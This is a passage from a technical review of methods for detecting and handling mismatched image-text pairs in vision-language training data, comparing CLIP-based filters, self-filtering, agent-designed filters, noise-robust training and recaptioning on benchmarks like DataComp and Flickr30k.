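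The small judge graded 20,000 new pairs from Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M. About 3,500 received a 9 or 10. Toibazar and colleagues compared these with the full set and with a random sample of the same size:

| Measure | All pairs | Random sample | Graded 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CLIP similarity | 0.298 | 0.297 | 0.313 |
| Perplexity of the captions (lower means more predictable text) | 170.2 | 168.6 | 137.2 |

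In a separate sample, average CLIP similarity rose steadily with the grade, from 0.27 for pairs graded 1–3 to 0.32 for pairs graded 9 or 10. Toibazar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the grades measure how well image and text match.

Evaluating the judge by CLIP similarity is circular if the judge is meant to improve on CLIP. When the judge correctly rejects a caption that CLIP overrates, the average CLIP similarity of the pairs it keeps goes down. A judge that copied CLIP would get the best possible result. The reported test statistic implies that similarities in these samples had a standard deviation of about 0.042. If the similarities are normally distributed, choosing the same number of pairs by CLIP score alone would give an average of about 0.36, far above the judge's 0.313.

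The similarity figures show that the judge isn't grading at random, and its agreement with CLIP suggests that it can detect gross mismatches. Showing that the judge is better than CLIP would require evidence that doesn't depend on CLIP, such as human judgements, deliberately swapped captions or a DataComp run. Toibazar and colleagues report no DataComp result.

They trained two captioning models, one on the 3,500 high-graded pairs and one on all 20,000. Gemini chose the first model's caption for 297 of 500 test images, or 59.4%. That is more than chance would explain and is good evidence that filtering helped. But Gemini had also supplied the grades that trained the judge, so it may have chosen captions because they were in the style it had graded highly. The test also can't show whether the judge was worth the extra compute, because it didn't include a third model trained on 3,500 pairs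 chosen by CLIP score.

### A model that filters its own training data

All the scorers so far rely on a model that someone has already trained, and comparisons usually leave out the data and compute that went into it. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, wanted to know whether a CLIP model could start from nothing and clean its own training data as it learned. In their main experiment, on DataComp's small pool, each round worked as follows:

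1. Train the model on 12.8 million examples drawn from the current mix. In the first round, the mix is the whole unfiltered pool.
2. Score every pair in the pool with the model as it now stands, using ordinary cosine similarity.
3. Mark the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.
4. Build a new mix in which the marked pairs have double weight and all the others remain at normal weight.
5. Continue training the same model on the new mix.

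The method ran for eight rounds and never deleted a pair. The model can therefore still learn from a difficult but correct pair that scores low in round two, and that pair can receive double weight in round five. Keeping every pair also limits a known danger of self-training, in which a model selects the examples it already handles well and becomes increasingly biased towards them.

This changes the data only mildly. The marked 30% of pairs, counted twice, make up 0.6/1.3, or about 46%, of each new mix. If 40% of a pool is mismatched and every marked pair is correctly matched, the mismatched share falls only to 0.4/1.3, or about 31%.

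| Training data | ImageNet | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Only the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| All pairs, with that top 30% at double weight | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Self-Filtering | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| New model trained on Self-Filtering's final mix | 9.9% | 19.7% |

The averages varied by about one point between runs, so only the ImageNet differences are clear. They suggest the mixing mattered more than the choice of scorer. Deleting pairs based on OpenAI's CLIP scores did worse than no filtering, but using the same scores to double the weight of good pairs helped. These models trained for eight times the standard length, so this fits the earlier DataComp result in which a strict filter lost its advantage when training ran ten times longer than usual.

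The last row also shows that the gain comes from better data, not from the order of the data. A new model trained on the final mix from the start did slightly better than the model trained on the changing mixes.

In another experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four separate models, each for the standard length. The first learned from raw web data, and each later model learned from the top 30% chosen by the one before. They averaged 13.5%, 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6%, while a model trained on data chosen by OpenAI's CLIP averaged 15.8%. Fang and colleagues found that models trained on raw web data make poor filters. Filtering with the first model gave about half the improvement that filtering with OpenAI's CLIP did, and repeating the process closed most of the gap. But a single model trained on the whole pool for as long as all four together averaged 18.4%, so starting afresh each time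 is a poor use of compute.

The steady improvement also qualifies Fang and colleagues' finding that better classifiers aren't always better filters, which came from comparing models trained on different data. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared successive versions of one model, classification and filtering improved together.

Self-Filtering needs no outside model or clean data, but it has to score the whole pool again in every round. The comparisons count training steps but not this scoring. For larger pools, Nicolicioiu and colleagues filtered the data in chunks of 12.8 million pairs, just before training on each chunk. This beat unfiltered training on the medium pool, the largest they tried.

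### A coding agent that designs its own filter

People designed all of these filters by testing and revising ideas. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave that job to coding agents, AI systems that can write scripts, run them and read the results. In their DataComp experiment, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 could inspect the pool's metadata, write a filter, submit the selected pairs for standard training, see the resulting scores and try again, for ten attempts per session.

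The experiment used the small scale. Dead links had reduced the pool from 12.8 million pairs to 8.77 million.

| Training data | 38-task average |
|---|---|
| Random half | 12.5% |
| All available pairs | 13.4% |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 score | 14.7% |
| Agent's best filter, averaged over sessions | 16.6% |

The agent beat the CLIP filter by 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.5 points T-MARS gained on the full small pool. Each training and evaluation cycle took about four hours on an H100 graphics processor, so a session of ten attempts used about 40 hours.

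Picking the best of ten noisy results could explain only a small part of the lead. The CLIP filter's score varied by about 0.3 points between runs, and with that much variation the best of ten runs would be about half a point above average. A more serious concern is that the agent saw its scores on the same 38 tasks that decided the final result. It could have adapted its filter to those tasks, and the experiment had no separate tasks to check whether it did.

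The agents were better at running experiments than at having new ideas. In the benchmark's main test, they had to choose 10,000 examples to train a model to follow instructions about images, and they mostly adjusted how many came from each source. When Kang and colleagues required Claude Code to adapt a published method at every attempt, its best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9. They did not report results for that variant on DataComp, so it is unclear whether it would produce a better filter for web pairs.

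### The strongest published filter

The highest published ImageNet result on DataComp's medium scale appears to be the 40.1% that Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, achieved. Their approach doesn't ask whether a text matches its image. It learns which pairs make a model better at chosen tasks:

1. A scoring model gives every pair in a batch a score, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
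2. A separate CLIP model takes one training step on the batch, with each pair counting according to its weight.
3. The updated CLIP model is tested on examples from the target tasks, such as ImageNet's training images.
4. The scoring model shifts weight towards pairs that made the CLIP model's error on those examples smaller.

For a pair with score sᵢ, the weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Used alone, this method reached 31.6% on ImageNet, but its average of 32.3% was slightly below that of the plain CLIP filter. Shechter and Carmon got much better results with M-FLYT, a version in which the scoring model learns only how to weight scores from 12 existing methods in a simple sum, rather than scoring pairs from scratch. M-FLYT reached 35.9% on ImageNet and averaged 37.1%.

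The final gain came from varying how often each pair appears in training. Most filters keep roughly the top 20% of pairs and use each equally often. Shechter and Carmon instead drew pairs at random according to their weights and subtracted 0.15 from a pair's score after each draw, which multiplies its chance of being drawn again by e^(−0.15), or about 0.86. A pair that starts 3 points ahead of another is therefore drawn about 20 more times before their chances are equal. The most favoured pairs appeared up to 56 times. This sampling raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.9% to 40.1%, but it raised the average only from 37.1% to 37.5% and made retrieval worse.

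The table collects the medium-scale results and marks those that are not directly comparable.

| Filter | ImageNet | Retrieval | 38-task average | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 21.9% | 25.8% | Yes |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% | 25.1% | 32.8% | Yes |
| Sieve with CLIP score | 30.3% | 27.8% | 35.4% | Yes |
| Filtering network, public data | 30.7% | 27.4% | 34.9% | Yes |
| T-MARS | 33.0% | 29.4% | 36.1% | Yes |
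| T-MARS with forgetting score | 33.8% | 28.5% | 36.2% | Yes |
| Filtering network, private data | 37.1% | 28.8% | 37.3% | Yes |
| M-FLYT | 35.9% | 31.0% | 37.1% | Nearly: 119 million of 128 million pairs |
| M-FLYT with repetition penalty | 40.1% | 29.2% | 37.5% | Nearly: 119 million of 128 million pairs |
| Self-Filtering | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% | No: small scale, eight times the usual training |
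| Coding agent | not given | not given | 16.6% | No: small scale, a third of the pairs missing |

The missing pairs put M-FLYT at a slight disadvantage. When Shechter and Carmon retested earlier filters on their reduced pool, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1 point.

M-FLYT's lead is much clearer on ImageNet than overall. On the same reduced pool, M-FLYT with a larger repetition penalty of 0.25 averaged 37.8%, the same as a combination of the private filtering network, *HYPE* and s-CLIPLoss. M-FLYT used public resources, but it needs 12 scores for every pair and training examples from tasks like those in the test. Shechter and Carmon tested it only on the small and medium scales. On the largest scale, the private filtering network has the best result of the filters described here.

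*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents a strong competitor to M-FLYT at the small scale. The method starts from a random selection of pairs, trains a model on it, and calculates how giving each pair slightly more weight would have changed the model's error on target examples. It then adds copies of pairs that would have reduced the error, removes copies of those that would have increased it, and repeats the process. It improved on the previous best filter by about as much as that filter had improved on random data. The calculation has to work backwards through a training run, and limited compute restricted the experiment to the small scale.

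Researchers disagree about whether a filter should use examples from the target tasks. When Maini and colleagues computed their forgetting score by fine-tuning on ImageNet instead of Conceptual Captions, ImageNet accuracy on a pool of 8 million LAION pairs rose from 22.3% to 25.3%. They rejected that version because it leaks information about the test into the training data. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a filter matched to the test tasks is less likely to help on new ones. Shechter and Carmon consider using target-task examples to be ordinary machine learning, in which one defines the goal and optimises for it.

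Their position is reasonable for a developer who knows what the model will be used for. But a filter of this kind can give a matched pair a low score because its subject doesn't appear in the target tasks, so the score is a poor guide to whether the text describes the image. T-MARS with the forgetting score is a better choice for finding mismatches in a general dataset. It has the highest average in the table among filters that use no examples from the test tasks, and anyone can reproduce it with public models and data.

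## Dropping, down-weighting or rewriting flagged pairs

Dataset builders can drop a flagged image-text pair, keep it but give it less weight in training, or keep the image and replace the text.

Each option has a drawback. *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) shows a picture, apparently of children in a gym, whose only web text was "image8.JPG". Dropping the pair removes the useless text but also a usable picture. According to Nguyen and colleagues, existing filters discard 60% to 90% of their starting data, whether or not the images are suitable for training. Down-weighting keeps the picture, but the model still learns to associate it slightly with the file name.

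Rewriting gives the picture a text that fits better, but captioning models can invent details. For the same picture, one model produced "a large crowd of kids perform during a dance show" and another described a school soccer match, so at least one of them invented the activity. When the original text is more than a file name, rewriting also discards any information its author gave about the picture.

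### Training that allows for mismatches

Researchers use the term noisy correspondence for mismatched pairs that a model treats as matched during training. The term and the first method for dealing with the problem come from Huang, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-modal Matching*. Their method, Noisy Correspondence Rectifier (NCR), relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, matched pairs therefore usually have a lower loss than mismatched ones. NCR works as follows:

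1. Briefly train two networks on all the pairs, each from a different random start.
2. Compute every pair's loss and fit the losses with a mixture of two bell curves. The curve with the lower average represents the matched pairs.
3. Calculate w, the probability that a pair belongs to the lower curve. Pairs with w of at least 0.5 count as clean, and the rest as noisy.
4. Give each pair a soft label between 0 and 1 for how well it seems to match.
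5. Continue training with the soft labels, with each network using the split that the other one made. Repeat from step 2 on every pass through the data.

For example, suppose 80% of pairs match and have an average loss of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 20% have an average loss of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A pair with a loss of 0.4 is fewer standard deviations from the mismatched average than from the matched one. But matched pairs are four times as common, so w is about 0.66 and the pair counts as clean.

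The soft label ŷ combines w with a second estimate, P. To get P, NCR measures how far the pair's similarity exceeds the average similarity of its image and text with other partners in the batch. It divides this lead by the average lead of the top 10% of pairs, and caps the result at 1. For a clean pair,

ŷ = w + (1 − w)P

For a noisy pair, NCR averages the two networks' values of P and does not use w. If P is 0.5 in the example, the soft label is 0.83.

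The soft label then sets a margin, which is how far the pair's similarity must exceed that of its strongest rival:

α̂ = α (m^ŷ − 1) / (m − 1)

L = [α̂ − S(I, T) + S(I, T′)]₊ + [α̂ − S(I, T) + S(I′, T)]₊

Here S(I, T) is the similarity of the pair's image and text, T′ is the other text in the batch most similar to the image, and I′ is the other image most similar to the text. The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and m to 10. A soft label of 1 then gives the full margin of 0.2, while 0.83 gives about 0.13, 0.5 gives about 0.05, and 0 gives no margin.

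The margin controls how far training pulls a pair together, but not how hard it pulls at each step. If a mismatched pair has a similarity of 0.1 and its strongest rival has 0.4, the loss is positive even with a margin of zero, so training keeps pulling the wrong text closer until the two similarities are equal. This may help explain why *Cross-modal Active Complementary Learning* (2023) found that soft margins give only limited protection, especially when many pairs are mismatched. The paper itself attributes this to unstable splits based on inaccurate predictions.

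Swapping the splits between networks in step 5 is meant to keep a network from reinforcing its own errors. Later methods still carry this risk, and *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Self-Reinforcing Errors Mitigation* (2023) argues that training guided by similarity scores reinforces its own errors.

### NCR compared with a perfect filter

Huang and colleagues tested NCR on Flickr30k after moving 20% or 50% of the training captions to other images. They built it on SGR, a model that compares regions of an image with words. For comparison, they trained SGR without NCR, both on all the pairs and on only the correct ones, which are what a perfect filter would leave. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct caption first for a test image.

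| Captions moved | SGR, unprotected | SGR, correct pairs only | NCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| 20% | 62.8% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 36.9% | 69.8% | 72.9% |

With 50% of the pairs mismatched, NCR beat even the perfect filter by 3.1 points. It also led by 2.1 points with no mismatched pairs, probably because it averages the similarities from two networks. Only about one point of the lead at 50% could therefore come from anything it learned from the mismatched pairs.

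The gain was smaller on real web data. With 150,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, SGR ranked the correct caption first for 35.0% of images and NCR for 39.5%.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on MS-COCO with some captions moved to other images. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked a correct caption first for 50.2% of images. This fell to 21.4% after training with 20% of captions moved, and to 10.9% with 50% moved. They did not report a run with the original captions, so fine-tuning may have caused some of the drop regardless of the moved captions.

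### Reusing the suspect pairs

Two methods from 2026 keep NCR's split but are designed to make more use of the noisy pairs. *PCSR* divides these pairs into two groups using a consistency score. A classifier trained on the clean pairs sorts images and texts into 256 categories, and the method records each image's category on every pass. The score is the number of times an image got its most frequent category minus the number of times it got its second most frequent.

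An image that landed in one category 18 times and another twice scores 16. *PCSR* assumes that the model understands such an image and that only its text is wrong, so it substitutes a caption from a clean pair with a similar category prediction. An image whose category keeps changing retains its own text, but with a loss that limits how much a bad pair can matter:

loss = (1 − p^0.7) / 0.7

Here p is the probability the classifier gives the image for the category predicted from its text. At p = 0.01, this loss is 1.37, while the usual logarithmic loss is 4.6. The formula also applies from image to text, and training still uses the ordinary ranking loss as well.

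Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Modal Neighbors Never Lie*, argue that any single replacement caption may be wrong or fit only roughly. Their method, IN²R, builds a new target from several captions:

1. Store the embeddings of up to 65,536 recent pairs that the other network is most confident about.
2. For a suspect pair, find the five stored images most similar to its image.
3. Take the text embeddings of those five pairs and combine them with a small network that gives less weight to outliers.
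4. Compare the combined embedding with every text in the current batch, and train the suspect image to match those texts in the same proportions.

If a photograph of a golden retriever has the caption "a sleeping cat", the images most similar to it should mostly show dogs, so the new target gives more weight to texts about dogs. The method does the same for the suspect text, using the images paired with similar texts.

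The next table uses the same Flickr30k measure as before. Liu and colleagues did not test an unprotected model, so the SGR, NCR and PCSR figures come from *PCSR*.

| Captions moved | SGR, unprotected | NCR | PCSR | IN²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.2% | 73.5% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 47.2% | 75.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| 60% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 72.8% | 75.1% |
| 80% | 13.7% | 1.4% | 63.1% | 68.5% |

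When 80% of the captions were wrong, NCR did worse than no protection, probably because it couldn't make a useful first split with so few correct captions.

Most of the benefit comes from no longer treating suspect pairs as correct. With 60% of captions moved to other images, PCSR trained only on the clean part reached 70.8%, 42 points above unprotected SGR. Training on the noisy part as well added 2 points. Discarding the noisy pairs in IN²R gave 70.0%, and keeping them with new targets added 5 points.

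Results on Flickr30k may understate the value of keeping suspect pairs, because each image has five captions. If 60% of captions move to other images independently, only about 8% of images lose all five, and the rest keep at least one correct caption. A web image usually has only one text, so dropping the pair loses the image. A large crawl, though, has plenty of other images to replace it.

On the 150,000 Conceptual Captions pairs, PCSR reached 43.7% and IN²R 45.2%. *PCSR* lists SGR without protection against mismatched pairs at 11.3%, but Huang and colleagues had already raised that to 35.0% by starting training with an easier version of the loss. Five years of work have gained about ten points over this stronger baseline on real web text.

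These methods are also hard to apply to billions of pairs. PCSR goes through Flickr30k 55 times, but a DataComp model trained on a whole pool trains on each pair only once, so there is no later pass in which to use a soft label. Self-Filtering uses a simpler form of down-weighting, which gives good pairs double weight, and this has worked on a pool of 128 million pairs.

A robust method may also look good only because its underlying model is better. In *PMPGuard*, Ouyang, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to use the parts of a caption that match a satellite image and suppress the rest. With no captions moved to other images, their model's average recall on RSITMD, a collection of captioned satellite images, was 35.0%. It fell to 29.6% with 80% moved. Recall for DOVE, an earlier model that assumes every pair is correct, fell from 33.3% to 28.7%. They describe their advantage over other models as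 clearer at high mismatch rates, but on these figures their lead over DOVE shrank from 1.7 points to 1.0.

### Correct pairs with a high loss

A correct pair can also have a high loss. If a model has seen few pangolins, an accurately captioned photograph of one may have as high a loss as a mismatched pair. Liu and colleagues criticise methods that select pairs by loss for wasting these hard but correct examples.

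NCR uses soft labels to let hard but correct pairs influence training even when they land in the noisy part of the data. In one test, most correct pairs in the noisy part got labels between 0.3 and 1, while most mismatched ones got labels between 0 and 0.5. Many hard pairs therefore kept some influence, but a label of 0.3 gives only about a ninth of the full margin.

In *ReCon*, Zha, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that some correct pairs will end up in the noisy part, because the model can still learn from them there. They consider a mismatched pair in the clean part more harmful, and before trusting a pair they check whether the relations among parts of the image resemble those among the words.

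Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval with Noisy Correspondence*, use an explicit weight for satellite images:

weight = cos(πℓ / 2γ) if ℓ is less than γ, and 0 otherwise

Here ℓ is the pair's loss and γ is a cutoff. A pair whose loss is a quarter of the cutoff gets a weight of 0.92, one at half gets 0.71, and one at three quarters gets 0.38. Pairs above the cutoff are dropped from the main loss, but a separate ranking loss still uses them. In that loss, the margin grows as a pair scores further below its rival, the opposite of NCR's rule. The larger margin helps if the pair is hard but correct, and does more damage if it is mismatched.

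Replacing the training target is riskier for unusual images. If PCSR's classifier consistently groups the pangolin with other small animals, PCSR may replace its correct caption with one about a lizard. IN²R could make a similar mistake if none of the five neighbours is a pangolin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on neighbours could smooth out "minority but valid representations".

Another option is to correct the model after training. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an existing CLIP model to forget mismatched pairs. The method learns an opposite for each text, roughly meaning "not this", and moves each flagged image toward the opposite of its own text. It flags a fixed percentage of each batch, so if that percentage is higher than the real share of mismatches, the model also unlearns some correct pairs.

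### Writing new captions

A captioning model can give the picture called "image8.JPG" a useful text, which down-weighting can't do. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on DataComp by running BLIP-2 on every image in the pools. On the 128-million-pair pool, the average CLIP similarity rose from 0.208 with the web texts to 0.251 with the new captions.

In their main mixture, Nguyen and colleagues kept the web text for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. They gave the other 70% new captions and dropped any that still scored below the same threshold. About half of the new captions passed. The table gives ImageNet accuracy followed by the 38-task average.

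| Training text | 12.8 million pairs | 128 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web texts | 2.5% / 13.2% | 17.6% / 25.8% | 45.9% / 43.7% |
| Top 30% of web texts | 5.1% / 17.3% | 27.3% / 32.8% | 57.8% / 52.9% |
| All new captions | 7.6% / 20.0% | 28.1% / 35.7% | 48.7% / 50.5% |
| Top 50% of new captions | 8.0% / 20.3% | 30.2% / 37.0% | 52.6% / 52.2% |
| Mixture | 7.6% / 19.7% | 31.7% / 36.8% | 59.8% / 55.1% |

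New captions alone worked best on the smallest pool. On the middle pool, the mixture had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table. On the largest pool, the mixture was best on both measures, and new captions alone scored more than five points below filtered web text on ImageNet.

The choice of images also mattered more as the pool grew. On the largest pool, keeping only images similar to ImageNet's raised the mixture's ImageNet accuracy to 64.3%. The same selection with web text alone reached 63.1%, so the new captions added just 1.2 points.

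Nguyen and colleagues took the top 30% of web pairs in the middle pool and changed only their captions, to separate the effect of the text from the choice of images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%, but the 38-task average rose from 32.8% to 34.6%, and retrieval on Flickr30k and MS-COCO improved by more than half. Even when the human text matched its image well, replacing it with a plainer description improved results on only some tasks and lowered them on others.

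### Better descriptions, less variety

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that new captions lose their advantage on large pools because they are too repetitive. They counted the distinct three-word sequences in a million captions from several models, then trained CLIP on each model's captions for the middle pool. The CoCa model here is an open captioning model trained on LAION data.

| Captioning model | Different three-word sequences | ImageNet | Flickr30k retrieval |
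|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.72 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on MS-COCO | 1.97 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| CoCa | 4.45 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa, fine-tuned on MS-COCO | 1.81 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

Fine-tuning the captioning models on MS-COCO made their captions plainer and less varied. Training on these captions improved retrieval, which uses similar captions, but lowered ImageNet accuracy. Fine-tuning also greatly raised the models' scores on a standard captioning test, so that test is a poor guide to which captions are best for training.

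CoCa, the model with the most varied captions, was also prone to imitating bad alt-text. It captioned a picture of a button "home-page-button.png" and identified a man in a chair as the actor Tilda Swinton at a film festival. Varied text helped with ImageNet despite such errors.

BLIP-2 also made factual mistakes, such as labelling a 2003 Mercedes-Benz as a 2002 model and giving a house a different street address. More often it left out a name. For example, "Greenberg Weathered Marble Plush Ivory Area Rug" became "a grey area rug on a wooden floor". The original text is better for training a model that should recognise product lines.

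The loss of names affects the trained models. Nguyen and colleagues compared a model trained on the top 30% of BLIP-2 captions with one trained on the top 30% of web texts. The two had almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The model trained on BLIP-2 captions scored 21.2 points higher on Flickr30k retrieval, but 9.7 points lower on identifying types of car, 8.9 lower on dishes and 4.9 lower on pet breeds. Missing names can't explain every loss, though, since the largest was 11.0 points on VOC 2007, a test of common objects.

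Rewriting also takes a lot of computing time. Captioning the pool of 1.28 billion images took 4,740 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 725 hours for computing CLIP embeddings and 960 for training a model on the result. That time is easier to justify if many models will use the captions.

Builders of large datasets have used rewriting in different forms. LAION-COCO, an early example, pairs 600 million LAION images with captions generated by BLIP and ranked by CLIP models. *MONET* also uses model-written captions. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) adds synthetic captions to social media data, aiming to capture both what interests users and what is visible.

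For a large general dataset, the evidence favours the mixture over replacing every text. Joining the web text and the new caption for high-scoring pairs gave 29.9% on ImageNet, against 31.7% for the mixture, and almost the same 38-task average. But the mixture's threshold has the same weaknesses as any CLIP filter. "The house where my grandmother was born in 1931" may score too low and be replaced with "a white farmhouse", while a caption with one wrong colour passes unchanged. Storing the original text beside the new caption takes little space and lets later users restore a name that the captioning model left out.

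## What filtering does to the models trained on the data

Filtering can help a model with one task and do little for another. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the filter, such as those in DataComp.

| Outcome | Did only the filter vary? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Yes | Clear gain at standard training lengths |
| Accuracy on images unlike the usual test images | Yes | Rises about as much as ordinary accuracy |
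| Retrieval | Yes | Usually a smaller gain |
| Overlap between generated captions and human ones | Yes | Filtering undoes half or more of the damage from swapped captions |
| Invented details in captions | Not measured directly | Unknown |
| Image generation | No, researchers added errors on purpose | A few errors helped |

In a comparison from DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive*, the measured benefit of filtering depended heavily on the evaluation task. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained CLIP models on 5.12 billion examples from a DataComp pool of about a billion pairs. One model used the raw pool. For the other, the company removed duplicate images and kept the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score. Average accuracy on 25 classification tasks rose from 50.4% to 56.6%, but retrieval performance rose only from 64.0% to 65.9%.

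Removing duplicates may account for part of both gains. The company had no reason to exaggerate them, since both models were baselines for its own method. The retrieval gain may be small partly because the company's retrieval average includes SugarCrepe, the test with slightly altered captions, and CLIP filtering does little to remove captions with errors of that kind.

### Captioning models trained on filtered data

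Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on captioning with the Flickr30k and MS-COCO data from their detection experiments, in which 40% of the captions had been moved to other images. They fine-tuned GIT, a captioning model pretrained on web data, on four versions of each dataset: all the pairs, the 60% ranked least suspect by CLIP similarity, the 60% ranked least suspect by LEMoN, and the original data from before the captions were moved.

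BLEU-4 measures how many runs of up to four words a generated caption shares with human captions. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words. Higher scores are better for both.

| Training data | Flickr30k BLEU-4 | Flickr30k CIDEr | MS-COCO BLEU-4 | MS-COCO CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, 40% swapped | 27.9 | 64.7 | 35.0 | 116.7 |
| Filtered by CLIP similarity | 29.6 | 71.5 | 37.8 | 126.5 |
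| Filtered by LEMoN | 29.5 | 72.5 | 38.0 | 126.7 |
| Original captions | 31.0 | 75.0 | 37.9 | 127.0 |

On MS-COCO, the swaps lowered BLEU-4 by 2.9 points, and CLIP filtering recovered 2.8 of them. On Flickr30k, filtering recovered 1.7 of the 3.1 points lost. CLIP similarity detected the swaps about equally well in the two collections, so the difference probably comes from their size. Flickr30k has 29,000 training images and MS-COCO nearly 83,000, so losing 40% of the pairs probably does more harm on Flickr30k.

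LEMoN detected more of the MS-COCO swaps than plain similarity did, but the captioning models trained on the filtered data were almost equally good. Zhang and colleagues point out that even perfect data would have added only two or three BLEU-4 points, which leaves little room for one filter to beat another. They also removed exactly the share of pairs they had corrupted. Someone cleaning a web crawl doesn't know that share, so they would lose more good pairs or keep more bad ones.

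The captioning scores barely measure invented details. If the human caption is "a man riding a horse on a beach" and the model adds "with a dog", the two captions still share a long run of words, so the false dog lowers the score only slightly. A direct test would be to train one captioning model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then count the things each model mentions that aren't in the pictures.

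### A selected million pairs against the full corpus

Zhang and colleagues also tested filtering on Conceptual Captions, where the errors are real. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on the 2.9 million pairs they could still download, and used it to rank the same pairs. They then trained one new model on the million pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, and another on the million ranked best using LEMoN. The table gives average accuracy on 15 tasks from VTAB, a collection of varied image classification tests.

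| Training data | Zero-shot | Classifier trained on 5 examples per class | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best million by CLIP similarity | 10.3% | 24.7% | 50.2% |
| Best million by LEMoN | 10.8% | 24.9% | 50.8% |
| All 2.9 million | 14.1% | 28.6% | 55.7% |

The full corpus gave the best results on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many imprecise captions still contain useful words, which a model can learn from in aggregate. One flagged caption, for example, was "fresh milk in the glass on colour background, illustration". Other flagged pairs were entirely wrong, in some cases because the website had replaced the image after Google indexed it.

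Zhang and colleagues trained every model with the same settings, including 20 passes through its data, so the full-corpus model also got more training. It processed about 58 million examples, compared with about 20 million for each of the other two. Some of its lead must come from the extra training, and a comparison with a model trained on a random million pairs would have shown how much. When Go and colleagues kept the best half of Conceptual Captions, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

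Nearly half of the gap in the zero-shot average comes from one task, Caltech-101, a set of photographs of common objects. The full-corpus model reached 51.4% on it, and the LEMoN model reached 29.0%.

DataComp avoids the problem of unequal training. On its small pool, Zhang and colleagues kept 3.5 million pairs with each method, and LEMoN averaged 16.8% over the 38 tasks, compared with 16.0% for CLIP similarity. Gadre and colleagues had reported 17.3% for CLIP filtering, but they had all 12.8 million pairs. Only 9.96 million were still online when Zhang and colleagues downloaded the pool, and 8.77 million when Kang and colleagues did so later. New and old filters should therefore be compared on the same surviving pairs, rather than by using scores published years earlier for the old ones.

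### Why the best fraction grows with training

Strict filters lose their advantage in long training runs, probably because the model sees the same pairs too often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly pairs become less useful when repeated. They trained CLIP models on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and averaged accuracy over 18 tasks.

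LAION's threshold of 0.28 kept about 10% of that pool. After 128 million training examples, a model trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher than one trained on the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the whole pool did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had trained on each pair about 35 times, while the other had trained on each pair three or four times.

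Goyal and colleagues explain this with an extended scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training. The usual version is

error = a · nᵇ + d

Here n is the number of examples seen, a is a positive constant, and d is the error that remains however long the model trains. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the error falls. Goyal and colleagues assume that b shrinks each time the model goes through the same data. On pass k it is

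b(k) = b · (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of repeats after which the data is half as useful. If n(k) is the total number of examples seen by the end of pass k, that pass multiplies the part of the error above d by

[ n(k) / n(k − 1) ]^b(k)

They ranked the pool by T-MARS score, divided the top 40% into four groups, and fitted the formula to the ImageNet error of models trained on each group. The exponent was −0.18 for the top tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth tenth.

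Suppose the top tenth has a half-life of 4 passes. After one pass, training can either repeat those pairs or use the same number of new pairs from the fourth tenth. The table shows how much each choice would cut the reducible error at that point and later in training.

| Passes already made through the top tenth | Repeat the top tenth | New pairs from the fourth tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
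| 3 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

After four passes over the best pairs, training on new pairs of lower quality is slightly more useful than a fifth pass. Goyal and colleagues found the same turning point with their fitted values.

The best fraction to keep therefore grows with the length of training. For ImageNet accuracy on this pool, the formula predicted that the top 10% would work best for training runs of up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Goyal and colleagues made these predictions from the separate groups, without training on combinations of them. When they then trained models on the combinations, the results came close to the predictions.

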